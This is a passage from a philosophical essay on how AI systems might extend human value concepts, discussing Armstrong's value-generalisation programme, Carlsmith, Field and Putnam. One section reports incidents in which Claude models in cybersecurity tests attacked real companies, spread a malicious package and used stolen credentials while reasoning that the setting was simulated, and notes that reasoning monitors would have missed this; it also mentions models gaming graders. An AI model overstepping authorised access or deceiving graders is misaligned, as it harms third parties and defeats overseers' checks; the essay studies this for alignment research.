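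Nor has anyone shown that a value concept meets the conditions. Suppose the concept is kindness, and X₁ and X₂ are what a person does in two different months. Someone who knows how kind the person is can still learn a lot about one month from the other, such as where the person works, so mediation fails. The proof needs only redundancy on Alice's side, so this failure alone would not prevent a translation, but redundancy is doubtful too. A person may have no occasion to be kind in one of the months, or may be kind only to people who can return the favour, which one month's behaviour might not reveal. Observers who agree on everything the person did may also disagree about whether it was kind. They are then using different functions f₁, and the theorem translates whichever one Alice uses.

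One commenter on *The Plan* doubted that the conditions would help with values at all. Concepts such as love and humour may come naturally to people because of how human minds work, and an AI with a different kind of mind might have no use for them. The theorem gives a partial answer. If two parts of the data each show whether people find a joke funny, an AI that predicts the data and explains the connection between those parts must represent that fact, even if its own sense of humour is very different. But the commenter also worried about how people's values would develop as they learned more, which no existing data shows. Another commenter thought the theory covered only toy cases, and compared the search for a single formula for good concepts to the search for a formula for a strong economy.

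### As a best-fit search

De Blanc's method carries out more of the search than any earlier proposal. The old model's tables define the roles of all its states at once. The candidates are all the possible maps, and the program searches them by trial and error. The sum measures how near a near-realizer is, a measure Lewis never offered. The weighting is crude because every state counts equally, and a random starting point breaks ties between whole maps. The method has no threshold, though designers could add one by rejecting any map whose sum exceeded a limit, which they would have to choose themselves.

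Natural latents contribute most to the third and fifth steps. They can guarantee that a good candidate exists inside a model that nobody knows how to read, and that no rival natural latent over the same data carries different information. The size of the errors could also serve as a kind of threshold, since a term whose latent is far from natural has no guaranteed translation. But the role specifies even less than de Blanc's, because it includes only information that can be learned from each of two parts of the data, and not why anyone would care about that information.

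## Values with no ground truth: extending "human" and "suffering"

De Blanc's maps and natural latents both depend on what models predict. Observation can show that a prediction was wrong, but not that a value is. Two people may agree about every observation either could make and still disagree about whether an embryo is a person. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) discuss such cases as "value splintering" and argue that AI alignment requires a safe way to extend the concepts involved.

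### Concepts with more than one successor

In physics an old concept usually has one clear successor. Energy before relativity isn't quite the same thing as energy after it, but the continuity is obvious. Armstrong told AXRP that temperature is less simple. One successor of the everyday idea of hot and cold is the physicists' quantity

T = ∂E/∂S

which is the rate at which a system's energy rises with its entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements it could be in. The other is how hot or cold things feel, which neuroscientists study. A metal railing and a wooden bench that have stood outside all night have the same temperature in the first sense, but the railing feels colder because metal carries heat away from the hand faster. If designers tell an AI to keep hospital patients warm, no thermometer reading will settle which successor they care about.

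Value concepts can split in the same way. Armstrong's example is honour, which has split into many meanings over the centuries since Homer, but a split can happen much faster. *Generalised models* mentions a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. The slides don't elaborate, but the history illustrates the point. Someone could be loyal to Croatia, communism and Yugoslavia together until 1991, when Croatia declared independence and they had to choose. What this person had said and done in 1985 might not have determined which loyalty would win.

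Legal equality is Armstrong's example of an extension that went well. The men who declared in 1776 that "all men are created equal" weren't proposing votes for women, but he thinks the suffragettes' demands followed fairly directly from their words. He doesn't think legal equality was already present in human nature. People's feelings about fairness depend heavily on the situation, and a skilled storyteller can make almost any behaviour look fair or unfair. Legal equality preserves some of those feelings, ignores others, and permits a good deal of inequality. If people started again from the same feelings, they might arrive at a quite different concept.

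Human rights have also been fairly easy to extend, partly because there is a wide gap between humans and every other living species. Some of the fiercest disputes concern embryos and fetuses, where there is no such gap. If Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, and valued some things that we don't, human rights would be much harder to define. Armstrong suggests that people could draw the boundary generously in such cases, or avoid creating the borderline beings. The second option keeps a concept workable by controlling what exists. That seems reasonable as a limit on what people create, but it would be a dangerous principle for a powerful AI, which could also simplify its definitions by getting rid of borderline beings that already exist.

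### Better and worse extensions without an essence

Armstrong concludes that there is no "true essence of human value" for an AI to find. People have pieces of values, formed in real and imagined situations, that contradict each other when anyone tries to write them down precisely. If there were an essence, alignment would be possible in theory, and the only question would be how to reach it. Without one, no theory shows that alignment must succeed or that it must fail. Armstrong therefore treats how well human values can be extended as a mostly experimental question.

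Jackson's moral functionalism relies on people's opinions converging after enough debate. Armstrong doesn't need convergence, because he would accept any of a family of adequate extensions. But somebody has to judge which extensions are adequate, and he grants that this judgement rests on values that themselves have to be extended. Despite this circularity, people today can already reject an AI that fills the universe with videos of smiling faces. The circularity is more worrying over a long series of small changes, because a society that had drifted into a strange idea of equality, one plausible step at a time, would probably regard the result as progress.

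One constraint Armstrong offers is that an agent's changes of goal should look, in retrospect, like the gradual discovery of a goal it had all along. This rules out some bad designs. For example, if people simply replace an agent's goal from time to time, the agent may have an incentive to cause or prevent the replacement. But the constraint doesn't determine which values the agent should end up with, because many incompatible sets of values could look like discoveries to the agent that arrived at them.

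One participant in *Dialogue*, an online exchange about whether there is a natural abstraction of good, holds nearly the opposite view. The participant says that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the leading language models stopped merely mirroring human values and grasped what it means to be good. If so, alignment researchers would have something to discover. But these models learned from much the same human writing, and their developers trained them towards similar standards of conduct, so they would probably agree about a lot even if no such abstraction existed.

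### Combining rival extensions

If an AI can't tell which of several extensions is right, it could try to do fairly well on all of them. The prudent agent in CoinRun maximised a plain average of two rewards. Armstrong's usual suggestion is to add their logarithms:

R = log R₁ + log R₂

A logarithm rises quickly at first and then more and more slowly, so each further gain under one hypothesis counts for less. Suppose an AI has learned from videos of happy people. R₁ is the number of happy people in the world, R₂ is the number of videos of them, and the AI can make a thousand videos with the resources that one happy person requires. If it spends a fraction x of its resources on people, the plain sum is proportional to x + 1,000(1 − x), which is highest when x is 0. The AI would make only videos. With logarithms the total is

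log x + log(1 − x) + a constant

which is highest when x is one half. The low price of videos affects only the constant, so it has no influence on the choice. The AI would waste half its resources, but there would be a lot of happy people.

Armstrong thinks many human values can be combined in this way because they tend to have diminishing returns. Most people have no idea how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but most answers they might give wouldn't lead to a world without art or a world without people. Similarly, he says that nobody knows the right balance between liberty and freedom from pain, but that a wide range of balances would be very good.

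The method fails when two extensions are directly opposed. Armstrong's example is a goal that values extreme suffering. A goal of making paperclips is easy to combine with human flourishing, because the AI can produce more of both, but no outcome satisfies both a goal that people flourish and a goal that they suffer. Let R₁ be the share of people who flourish and R₂ the share who suffer, and suppose that everyone does one or the other. The sum of the logarithms is then highest when half of them suffer, so an AI that started in a world without suffering would deliberately create some.

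Even when the candidates don't directly oppose each other, the result depends on which ones are on the list. If ten equally weighted extensions each value something different, the right one gets a tenth of the resources. Armstrong calls conservative combination a placeholder for a fuller method, which seems right. Conservative combination can make up for uncertainty about how to weight a few sensible candidates, but something else has to remove the bad ones first.

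### The value generalisation programme

In July and August 2026 Armstrong set out a research programme on this problem and began looking for staff and funding. Its goal is what he now calls value generalisation, the ability to extend human values correctly to situations new to both the AI and people. He points out that anyone could already give an AI model their passwords, email and bank account, along with a note about what they want. People mostly don't, because they can't rely on it to understand their interests in situations its training and instructions didn't cover.

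Armstrong distinguishes the kind of generalisation he wants from two others. An AI generalises naively if it just applies its existing categories to new cases. In guided generalisation, people keep correcting it, so the good judgement comes from them. He wants explicit generalisation, in which the AI can extend concepts reliably on its own, though it may still benefit from human help. The programme has three stages:

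1. Recognise that a situation is new in a way that could affect values. New situations are common and most of the differences are harmless, so the AI has to pick out the few that matter.
2. Select the concepts that bear on the situation. An AI that can do this can also ask a person a useful question.
3. Reach a verdict, criticise it, and revise it, including in response to outside feedback.

One of Armstrong's older examples shows how much this would involve. In it, someone genetically engineers a humanoid race whose members strongly want to be slaves but don't enjoy it. Ordinarily, if someone consents to an arrangement and wants it to continue, that is at least some evidence that it is good for them. In the first stage, an AI would have to notice that this evidence is worthless here because somebody designed the wish. It would then approve if it considered only consent and object if it considered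 only suffering, so it would probably need further concepts, such as responsibility for creating a person with a certain desire. It might conclude that nobody should create such people, but it would still have to decide how to treat those who already exist.

In the second stage, the AI would have to consider why people care about consent as well as which cases they have labelled, so it would use more of a term's role than the image and CoinRun experiments did. Armstrong hasn't explained how it would do this. When a commenter asked whether he planned to train models on transcripts of people reasoning about new moral problems, he said no, though transcripts would help with the third stage. Citing the psychologist Gary Klein's work on expertise, he argued that skilled people often recognise that something is wrong before they can put it into words. He hopes to copy the structure of that ability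 but has kept some of the details private.

In 2022, another commenter had raised a difficulty about the step after recognition. An image classifier can show people the pictures on which two rules disagree, but in a more advanced AI, the concepts that diverge may be too complicated for anyone to inspect. The AI could use its own intelligence to work out how to consult people, but only if it was already motivated to learn what they wanted. Recognising the conflict would then no longer protect people from an AI with the wrong motives.

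### Updating the features and updating the goal

Armstrong also gives a formal contrast between learning about the world and extending a value. Let F be the features an agent uses, h the history of what it has observed, and V a goal stated in terms of F. In simplified notation, the two tasks are

updating features: (F, h) → F′

extending values: (F, V, h) → (F′, V′)

The first task succeeds if the features F′ are useful for U, a goal defined on the world itself. They are useful if the agent can use them to state a goal where policies that do well by that goal also do well by U, and policies that do badly by either do badly by both. Features that are good enough to state a goal may fail this test. In *Pac-Man*, the score is enough to state the player's goal but not enough to play the game.

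The second task has no equivalent test, because a designer who could write down the right U would not need the AI to extend V. In Armstrong's example, a boat in a racing game earns the most points by going round in circles. The agent can discover this by exploring, but it would also have to work out that circling isn't a good way to extend its designers' intended goal. Armstrong suggests that a candidate for V′ is probably a poor substitute if it has suddenly become very easy to maximise. This clue is useful but not conclusive, since a new vaccine can also make it much easier to save lives.

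A commenter asked how anyone would verify that the AI's actions met its moral goals. Armstrong replied that, with a good theory of generalisation, researchers could test and partly prove that an AI extends human values at least as well as any human would. He compared this to numerical methods that limit the total error, not just the error at each step. But those methods measure error against an exact answer. Researchers could compare an AI with people, but would need another standard for "as well as" where people disagree.

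*Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) concludes from the same contrast that research on extending values will, unfortunately, also make AIs more capable. To get from "smiling" to "happy", an AI has to learn how smiles relate to hormones, brain activity and what people say about their feelings. A method that can do this for human happiness could also do it for almost any other goal. Armstrong wants the work to start early, while AIs are weaker and easier to control. He favours a company over an academic project, partly because a company can keep dangerous methods secret, and he would give ownership of those methods to an independent ethics board. He admits that the board would have little power if the staff could leave and continue the research elsewhere.

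### Concepts that a value system has to keep

Scientists refined the concept of heat and discarded vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special life force. An AI that only predicts the world can likewise refine or discard any concept that stops being useful. It might even stop using "human" and "money" and model everything as atoms. Armstrong argues that an AI can't simply discard the concepts that define its values. If its goal is to avoid human suffering, it can redefine "suffering" and make the concept more complicated, but it can't decide that the concept is no longer needed. Some concept, or mixture of concepts, must still fill the role of "human" even if it no longer helps with prediction.

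Best-fit reference has no such rule, because it allows a term to refer to nothing. Mackie held that "value" refers to nothing, and Lewis thought that whether to agree was largely a matter of temperament. Armstrong's rule in effect makes that choice for the machine in advance. There is a good practical case for the rule, because an AI that lost track of people would be far more dangerous than one that lost track of diamonds, as the imaginary diamond maker AIXI-atomic did.

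But people have sometimes been right to drop a concept they used to state their values. Many people in seventeenth-century Europe wanted protection from witches. If an AI of that period had kept this goal but learned that nobody can cast spells, the rule would have required it to keep applying the word "witch" to something. The best remaining candidates would have been people whose neighbours had already accused them. It would have been much better to conclude that there are no witches.

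Armstrong could reply that people really wanted protection from harm, and that "witch" came from a false theory about where harm came from. He gave a similar answer about the bank balance and the blockchain, saying that the AI should find the values behind the wish for money and treat the rest as a factual question. This resembles Arbital's advice to go back to what people cared about before they adopted a mistaken theory. But the rule then applies only to basic values, and the AI needs a way to tell which ones are basic. Suffering seems clearly basic, while "human" is less clear, because someone might care about humans only because they can suffer, think and love. Those concepts could then eventually replace "human".

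### A plucked chicken

According to an old story, Plato defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes responded by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong based an informal test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on this story. In his prompt, a scientist defines human beings by their upright posture and lack of natural clothing. A listener, A, grabs "one of his fellows", B, by the neck and argues that B isn't really human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener, C, says that B fits the definition and that it would be wrong to exclude him.

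Claude sided with C, explaining that many humans are small, pale or slow, and that the definition doesn't mention any of these properties. It recognised the similarity to the story about Plato and suggested that A should have used a plucked bird instead, but it never considered that B might be a plucked bird.

Armstrong sees this as a failure to notice that a description doesn't fit the situation. He argues that language models are already good at discussing concepts, but only once somebody has supplied the right ones. Leaving out the central facts can make a loving relationship sound like slavery, or slavery sound ideal, and an AI that reasons perfectly from such a description will still reach the wrong verdict.

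That is an important weakness to look for, but the trial is weak evidence of it. Armstrong reported one answer to one prompt and had no comparison group of people. He accepted that the prompt was misleading and said that this was the point. But "one of his fellows" strongly suggests a person, and many human readers would probably have answered as Claude did. A commenter added that Diogenes's audience could see the chicken, whereas a phrase like "a featherless biped" gives a model only about 83 bits of information. Armstrong accepted that a model with a good system for describing scenes could solve this problem, but he expected such systems to fail somewhere else. He cited self-driving cars, which still need human oversight, as an example of repeated fixes that leave the underlying fault in place.

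### Mathematics and strong generalisation

The trial reflects a broader claim that current language models lack "strong generalisation", the mix of abilities that lets people follow what is happening in an unfamiliar situation and still pursue their aims. Armstrong models them as systems that recombine enormous amounts of training data in sophisticated ways. On this view, experts get more out of them because they supply the missing ability themselves.

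In autumn 2026, AI models solved well-known open problems in mathematics, which is evidence against this claim. The solutions can't have been in the training data, because nobody had found them before. Armstrong could still say that the models were recombining known techniques, but mathematicians do a lot of that too, and if the claim is compatible with all these results, it doesn't rule out much.

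However, the results are much less damaging to his argument about values. A model searching for a formal proof has a definite standard of success, because a computer can check the proof, but nothing can check a proposed extension of "suffering" in this way. Armstrong also says that the programme doesn't depend on the claim about language models. If AIs develop strong generalisation without help, his research adds less danger but becomes more urgent, because someone has to build the extension of values into the AIs' goals before the AIs become too capable.

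Another commenter thought that language models already have most of what the programme is meant to provide. Because they learn to imitate people from a huge amount of human writing, their values should extend about as far as people's do and become uncertain where people would, though further training can damage this ability. The commenter added that humans evolved to care about their reputations and behave less well when nobody is watching, and that a model would inherit this too. Learning from human writing seems a fair explanation of why chatbots handle many new moral questions sensibly. But Armstrong is mainly concerned with the difference between an AI that knows what people would consider best and one that acts on it. The late copies of o3 that broke promises to please their grader had also learned from human writing.

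### Carlsmith on philosophy as generalisation

Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), describes much the same task as Armstrong does but disagrees about which part is hard. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity. He says philosophers spend much of their time extending concepts to unusual cases. They might define knowledge as justified true belief, look for odd cases where the definition seems to give the wrong answer, and then revise either the definition or their opinion of the case. They hope to reach a reflective equilibrium, in which their principles and judgements about cases fit together. The familiar cases are like training data, and the unusual ones are like inputs from outside the training distribution.

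This process can change the verdict on familiar cases, unlike a refactoring in Armstrong's original formalism. A person who thinks carefully about animals may decide that eating meat, which had always seemed fine, is wrong. Any method that treats the original labels as fixed would rule out that kind of moral progress.

Carlsmith asks for "human-like" philosophy rather than correct philosophy because he suspects that some questions have no objectively correct answer. Whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments may depend on how one extends existing moral practice, and people may care that an AI extends it as they would, even if they can't say how they would. He thinks the same may be true of whether a concept survives a change in scientific theory. Like Lewis, he thinks this may depend partly on whether people are disposed to keep using the concept.

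Carlsmith divides the problem into capability (whether an AI can do the kind of philosophy people would endorse on reflection) and disposition (whether it does). He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the capability by default, whereas Armstrong thinks researchers have to build it deliberately. The mathematical results give Carlsmith's expectation some support, but he notes that ethics provides no empirical feedback on whether an answer was right. Both agree that knowing how people would extend a concept isn't enough.

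They also disagree about how often strange cases will matter. Armstrong expects an AI that maximises a goal to seek out odd cases where its score and the intended result differ. Carlsmith replies that a concept only has to withstand the pressure a particular AI puts on it. An AI that uses a concept of honesty to regulate its behaviour, without trying to be as honest as possible, will put less pressure on that concept. Many of the most dangerous actions, such as killing everyone or lying about one's motives, are easy to classify as bad. He adds that borderline cases often matter less. If someone values life, the features that make it unclear whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive may also make the pattern less valuable. That is plausible for the pattern, but less reassuring about Neanderthals or the engineered slaves, who could suffer as much as we do despite being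 borderline cases of some of our concepts.

Carlsmith's main example of a difficult case with very high stakes is manipulation. Brainwashing is clearly manipulative, but it is much less clear when emotional rhetoric is. An AI that can predict how people will respond to everything it says will face this question constantly, and it often can't ask them because the situation may be too complicated to explain or there may not be time. The explanation can itself be manipulative if the AI knows that its wording will determine whether people approve or object. Armstrong makes a related point about coercion. People would want an AI to say "Do this or your child dies; no time to explain" if that were true, but not if the AI had arranged the danger or could have prevented it earlier.

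Carlsmith suggests collecting examples of people extending a concept as they face a real decision, which he thinks would be more useful here than most academic papers. He also wants researchers to observe what happens when AIs reflect on their own values in a safely contained setting. Some difficult questions, such as how to govern space colonisation, could wait until AIs can help with them, but researchers need to address manipulation before then because the AIs that help with this research will already be in a position to manipulate them.

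### Models told that they were in a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents from that year in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to find secret information on a target machine. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The incidents can be read as a practical case of concepts that usually apply together no longer doing so, although Anthropic doesn't describe them this way. It attributes them to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task.

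On the alternative reading, "a system I am allowed to attack" had features that normally go together in such tests: the machine is within reach, its name matches the instructions, and an attack harms nobody. The error separated these features. The models needed to recognise that the situation was new in a way that mattered for values, which is the first stage of Armstrong's programme.

This reading fits Claude Opus 4.7 fairly well. The model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched the fictional target's. It almost never questioned this assumption. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. It apparently gave some weight to authorisation but relied on poor evidence of it.

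The reading fits Claude Mythos 5 badly. It uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. But when Anthropic showed individual results from the incident to other copies of the model, without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise the results as signs of a real system. As the hints that the systems were real grew stronger, the model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but didn't change its behaviour much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It seems to have had most of the ability it needed to recognise the situation, so in Carlsmith's terms the failure looks more like one of disposition.

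The incident also shows how a misleading description can affect a second system. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated and the actions as harming no one.

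## Parts of the search that none of the methods performs

This example of a best-fit search for "good" is small enough to do by hand. It has four platitudes, with invented weights, and two candidates.

| Platitude | Weight | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodness covers the familiar cases | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Judging something good tends to motivate people | 2 | Yes | No |
| Goodness doesn't depend on anyone's opinion | 1 | No | Yes |
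| Goodness doesn't vary without some other difference | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Score | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The last platitude means that if one act is better than another, the two must also differ in some other way, such as who got hurt. Candidate A could be Lewis's proposal, roughly whatever people would desire to desire under ideal conditions. Candidate B could be whatever increases total well-being, since a person can see that an act would do this and still not care. Suppose both agree with ordinary judgement about every familiar case.

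A wins by 6 to 5. But if independence from opinion has a weight of 2 and motivation a weight of 1, B wins by 6 to 5. If the two count equally, A and B tie, and under Lewis's rule "good" refers to nothing. It also refers to nothing if the threshold is 6.5, whichever candidate is ahead. Mackie reached the same result by, in effect, requiring both motivation and independence.

Only the weights of those two platitudes affect the order, because A and B do equally well on the rest. The other weights still affect whether A and B pass the threshold of 6.5 out of 7, or about 93%. If coverage of familiar cases counted for 30 instead of 3, A would score 33 out of 34 and B 32 out of 34, and both would pass. "Good" could therefore gain a referent just because somebody had added easily satisfied claims to its role.

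A system that receives only labelled cases has only the information in the first row of the table, where A and B both score 3 out of 3. It has no reason to prefer either, but the choice could matter a great deal, because a powerful AI might be able to change what people would desire to desire. Under A, unless the definition is tied to people's present dispositions, the AI could make almost anything good by changing people until they valued it, which it couldn't do under B.

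### What labels leave out

More labels would not fill in the other three rows. Almost any classifier satisfies the last platitude, because a fixed rule gives identical inputs the same answer, so that platitude can't help distinguish one rule from another. The platitude about motivation concerns the people who judge an act, and a picture of the act tagged "good" doesn't show whether the person who tagged it went on to do anything similar.

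Independence from opinion is harder still, because every label is someone's opinion. Any set of labels that fits "good" also fits "what the labelers call good", which is how the reporter in the diamond vault could learn to predict what people would say. Designers could add hypothetical cases, such as a society that approves of slavery, and label the slavery bad. That would count against defining goodness by the opinions of the people in the example, but not against defining it by the opinions of the labelers.

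Armstrong's simple example shows that two agents can agree on cases without modelling any of the same features. The agents sort rubes and bleggs, and each models only two of the objects' features. They agree about every object in training, so someone who saw only their answers would think they had the same concept.

He also suggests using people's beliefs about a concept to trigger warnings. Suppose people think an AI recognises pandas by their white bodies and black arms. They can give it many examples, not used for training, of animals with and without that pattern. The AI checks that the pattern matches its own category in training, and warns people if the two later diverge. A platitude can therefore trigger a warning, but this method doesn't use it to settle which candidate is better.

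A current language model could write hundreds of platitudes about "good" in a few minutes, but ACE, DivDis and de Blanc's formula cannot use a sentence about motivation.

### Where the weights would come from

Philosophers of science have the same trouble with much less contentious words. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, says the main puzzle about theoretical definitions is that nothing seems to determine which assumptions belong in them. He accepts that the definitions are imprecise, but argues that this is normally harmless because it doesn't normally make it unclear what a term refers to.

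The search for "good" helps explain when he would be right. If B failed on independence as well as motivation, A would satisfy everything B did and more, and would win under any positive weights. Weights decide the winner only if each candidate satisfies something that the other doesn't. *Meaning spaces* describes a similar condition in terms of distance, with reference being stable when a term has no rival referents nearby and unstable when the candidates are densely packed. "Mars" has no serious rival referents, while "good" has many, partly because moral philosophers have searched for them for centuries.

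"Luminiferous ether", the supposed medium of light waves, also has more than one candidate referent. *How theoretical terms effectively refer* (Rivat, 2025) discusses whether the term referred to what physicists now call the electromagnetic field. Both are continuous, store the energy of light, and carry light at a finite speed. But James Clerk Maxwell's ether was also mechanical and made of molecules, unlike the field. The term refers to nothing if those properties are essential. If they are ignored completely, it may refer to the field, but so little of the description remains that it could just as well refer to space-time with photons in it.

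The person who sets the weights may also know which answer they want. *Making Full Use of Heterogeneous Reference Potential* (Thorsteinsson, 2017) discusses this as a problem for Philip Kitcher's theory of reference. The beliefs that supposedly fixed a term's reference turn out to be ones people selected afterwards, not ones the scientists of the time had singled out. A historian who knows about the electromagnetic field can emphasise whatever the ether had in common with it. An engineer who has already seen candidates A and B could likewise choose weights that favour A, and the engineer's preference would then look like the result of a search.

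Designers could fix the weights in advance by asking people to compare imperfect candidates. Anyone who thinks A deserves the word "good" more than B does gives motivation more weight than independence, and with enough such answers, designers could rank the platitudes. But people disagree about A and B, and none of the methods includes a way to combine their answers.

### When nothing fits well enough

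DivDis always returns a head, and de Blanc's program returns a map even when every map is poor. Armstrong's original formalism does allow a reward to have no natural continuation, but he later ruled this out for the concepts that define an AI's values.

The imaginary diamond maker AIXI-atomic kept acting even when nearly every universe it believed in scored zero. To make it stop at that point, its designers would have needed a result separate from the score to indicate that "diamond" had lost its referent, and a rule for what to do next.

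It would also help to learn early that a term refers to nothing. Scientists usually learn this from the theory that replaces the old one. Rivat proposes a test that physicists could use sooner, which asks whether the supposed referent can be specified within the range of conditions where the current theory is accurate. If its description depends on claims about what lies far outside that range, the term may well refer to nothing. If the core of the description would stay much the same under many plausible wider theories, the term's reference is probably stable.

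An AI could try something similar with a concept from training by imagining many ways the world might be outside the training environment and checking how much of the concept's description still holds. This seems promising for "diamond", but for "good" it lacks a starting point. Rivat's range is where a theory's predictions are correct, and no instrument can determine where people's moral judgements are correct.

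### Newtonian "mass"

When candidates tie, most of the methods ask a person, as with the single bit of feedback in CoinRun, or take an average. Without such a rule, the agent still favours one candidate. In the maze experiments, Brown and Young found that salient features drove behaviour. Philosophers have another option, which Hartry Field introduced in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973).

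His example was the word "mass" as physicists used it before Einstein. Armstrong lists mass as a feature that splinters, and AXRP uses it to introduce concept extrapolation. Relativity distinguishes two quantities. An object's rest mass, m₀, is the same at every speed, while its relativistic mass, m, grows with its speed v:

m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. Newtonian physicists believed that an object's mass doesn't depend on how fast it moves, and also that its momentum is its mass times its velocity. Rest mass satisfies the first belief but not the second, and relativistic mass satisfies the second but not the first. At 60% of the speed of light, an object with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. At the speed of an airliner, the two differ by less than one part in a trillion, so nothing in Newtonian practice favoured either.

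If the two beliefs have equal weight, these near-realizers tie, and Lewis's rule would leave "mass" with no referent. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field held that the word partially referred to both quantities and that there is no fact about which one it really meant.

Field's later paper *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* explains what is wrong with saying that such a word refers to nothing. Before Newton, people used "heavier than" without distinguishing mass from weight. If the phrase referred to nothing, nobody at the time said anything true by calling one object heavier than another, which Field finds hard to accept. He suggests that a comparison is definitely true if it holds for both mass and weight. A 10-kilogram stone is definitely heavier than a 5-kilogram stone beside it. But if the 10-kilogram stone is on the Moon, where it weighs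 about 16 newtons, and the 5-kilogram stone is on Earth, where it weighs about 49, there is no fact about which is heavier in the old sense of the phrase.

The same rule would work for "good". An act that is good under both A and B is definitely good. If an act is good under A but bad under B, such as changing people until they value cruelty, the question of whether it is good has no answer yet.

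### A tie is not always ignorance

Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people haven't expressed in enough detail from preferences that are underdefined. More feedback settles the first kind but isn't enough for the second, so the AI has to resolve that ambiguity some other way.

Field draws a similar line between questions whose answers nobody can find and questions that have no answer. Some questions about the inside of a black hole have answers, even if physics implies that nobody could ever learn them. The question of whether a moderately wealthy man is rich may have no answer, even for someone who knows everything about his finances. Timothy Williamson disagrees and holds that such questions always have an answer, though people may be unable to discover it.

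An agent that gives A and B a probability of 50% each and maximises the average acts as if Williamson were right, since it treats the true meaning of "good" as a hidden fact. On Field's view, there may be no such fact to assign probabilities to. A person who then picks A has made a decision about the word, which may be useful. The system shouldn't treat that decision as a discovery of what people already meant, and it should probably let them change their minds.

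Field also shows that indeterminate words can constrain each other's interpretation. In an example he takes from Robert Brandom, an isolated community discovers complex numbers and calls the two square roots of −1 "/" and "\\". Either symbol could correspond to our i, and no mathematical fact favours one. But the community believes that each is the negative of the other, so they can't both correspond to i. Anyone who translates the symbols has to interpret them as a pair, and an AI with several unsettled value terms would face the same constraint. If "good" and "harm" have two readings each, the ordinary belief that harm is bad may be false on some of the four combinations. A method that averages over each word's readings separately would include those combinations.

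Disagreement between two candidates doesn't show that a word has split, either. McGee (2005) points out in *Two Conceptions of Truth?* that conflicting measurements of mass would not have been enough for Einstein to show that there were two quantities. Physicists could have said that mass was always rest mass and that some procedures gave wrong results for fast-moving objects. Einstein needed a theory in which each quantity was useful. Similarly, when two heads of an image classifier disagree, one may just be wrong.

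McGee thinks people should be reluctant to split concepts. In Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus defines justice as the advantage of the stronger. Socrates could have calmed him by agreeing that this was one of several conceptions of justice, but he rejected the definition outright. A system that divided its effort among all proposed meanings of "justice" would give a share to Thrasymachus's definition.

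Christina McLeish has extended Field's idea to words that may not refer to anything. She argues that for many terms from past science, the reasons to say they referred are about as strong as the reasons to say they didn't, so any firm choice would be arbitrary. She suggests that such terms partly referred and partly failed to refer. In the search for "good", this could soften the threshold of 6.5, which A misses by only half a point. But a designer would have to decide what an agent should do with a goal that partly fails to refer.

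Designers also could not list every tie in advance, because future physicists may find distinctions that nobody can draw today. Field notes that Newton in effect discovered that "heavier than" was indeterminate, and that Einstein then discovered the same about "more massive than".

### Pointing at samples

All of this assumes that people's beliefs determine what a word refers to. Putnam (1973) argued against that assumption using Twin Earth, an imaginary planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Putnam held that they were still talking about different liquids, because the word refers to whatever has the same nature as the samples around its speakers.

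Training on labelled examples looks more like Putnam's account than like Lewis's method. Tagging a photograph of a mushroom "edible" identifies a sample, and the explanation of what makes it edible can come later. If Putnam's account is also right for "good", the platitudes about motivation and opinion are just beliefs that might be false, and labels that omit them leave out nothing essential.

A sample is always a sample of many things. Every smiling face marked "HAPPY" is a sample of both a happy face and a printed word. Rivat describes the same problem in Galileo's use of "heaviness" for whatever makes objects fall near the Earth. The cause could be a property inside each object, a force between the object and the Earth, the curvature of space-time, or a collection of gravitons, and pointing at falling objects doesn't determine which of these "heaviness" refers to.

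Many philosophers therefore combine samples with descriptions. In Rivat's reconstruction of a theory by Stathis Psillos, a term refers to something under three conditions:

- People introduced or use the term for whatever causes certain observations.
- That cause fits the theory's core description of what explains them.
- The description captures the properties that the explanation can't do without.

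The last two conditions bring back a role, and somebody again has to decide which properties are indispensable. Rivat thinks that even this combination can't single out one of Galileo's candidates, because several may be equally plausible at different scales. Brigandt (2005) argues similarly in *Reference Determination and Conceptual Change* that the causal theory doesn't fully explain how terms like "homology" refer, even when descriptions are added. Biologists use "homology" for a structure that different species share through common descent, such as a human arm and a bat's wing.

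Critics also say that samples make reference too easy, since something always causes the observations. Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, notes that the causal theory has trouble explaining how a term could ever fail to refer. The image classifiers have much the same problem, because a network that searches for whatever the samples have in common will nearly always find something. Hao proposes including the experimental conditions in the causal description, so that the description can remain exactly true after the theory changes. For a trained system, this would mean recording the training environment along with the labels, which Armstrong recommends for other reasons.

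There is also some reason to think that "good" works differently from "water". The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined a Moral Twin Earth, where people use "good" to guide their actions, as we do, but apply it to acts that share a different underlying property. If we met them, we would probably say that they disagreed with us about what is good, whereas Putnam says that people who call the two liquids "water" are talking about different things. If so, the connection with action matters more to "good" than any hidden nature its samples share, and the comparison with samples defends labels better for "diamond" than for "good".

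### From a verdict to an action

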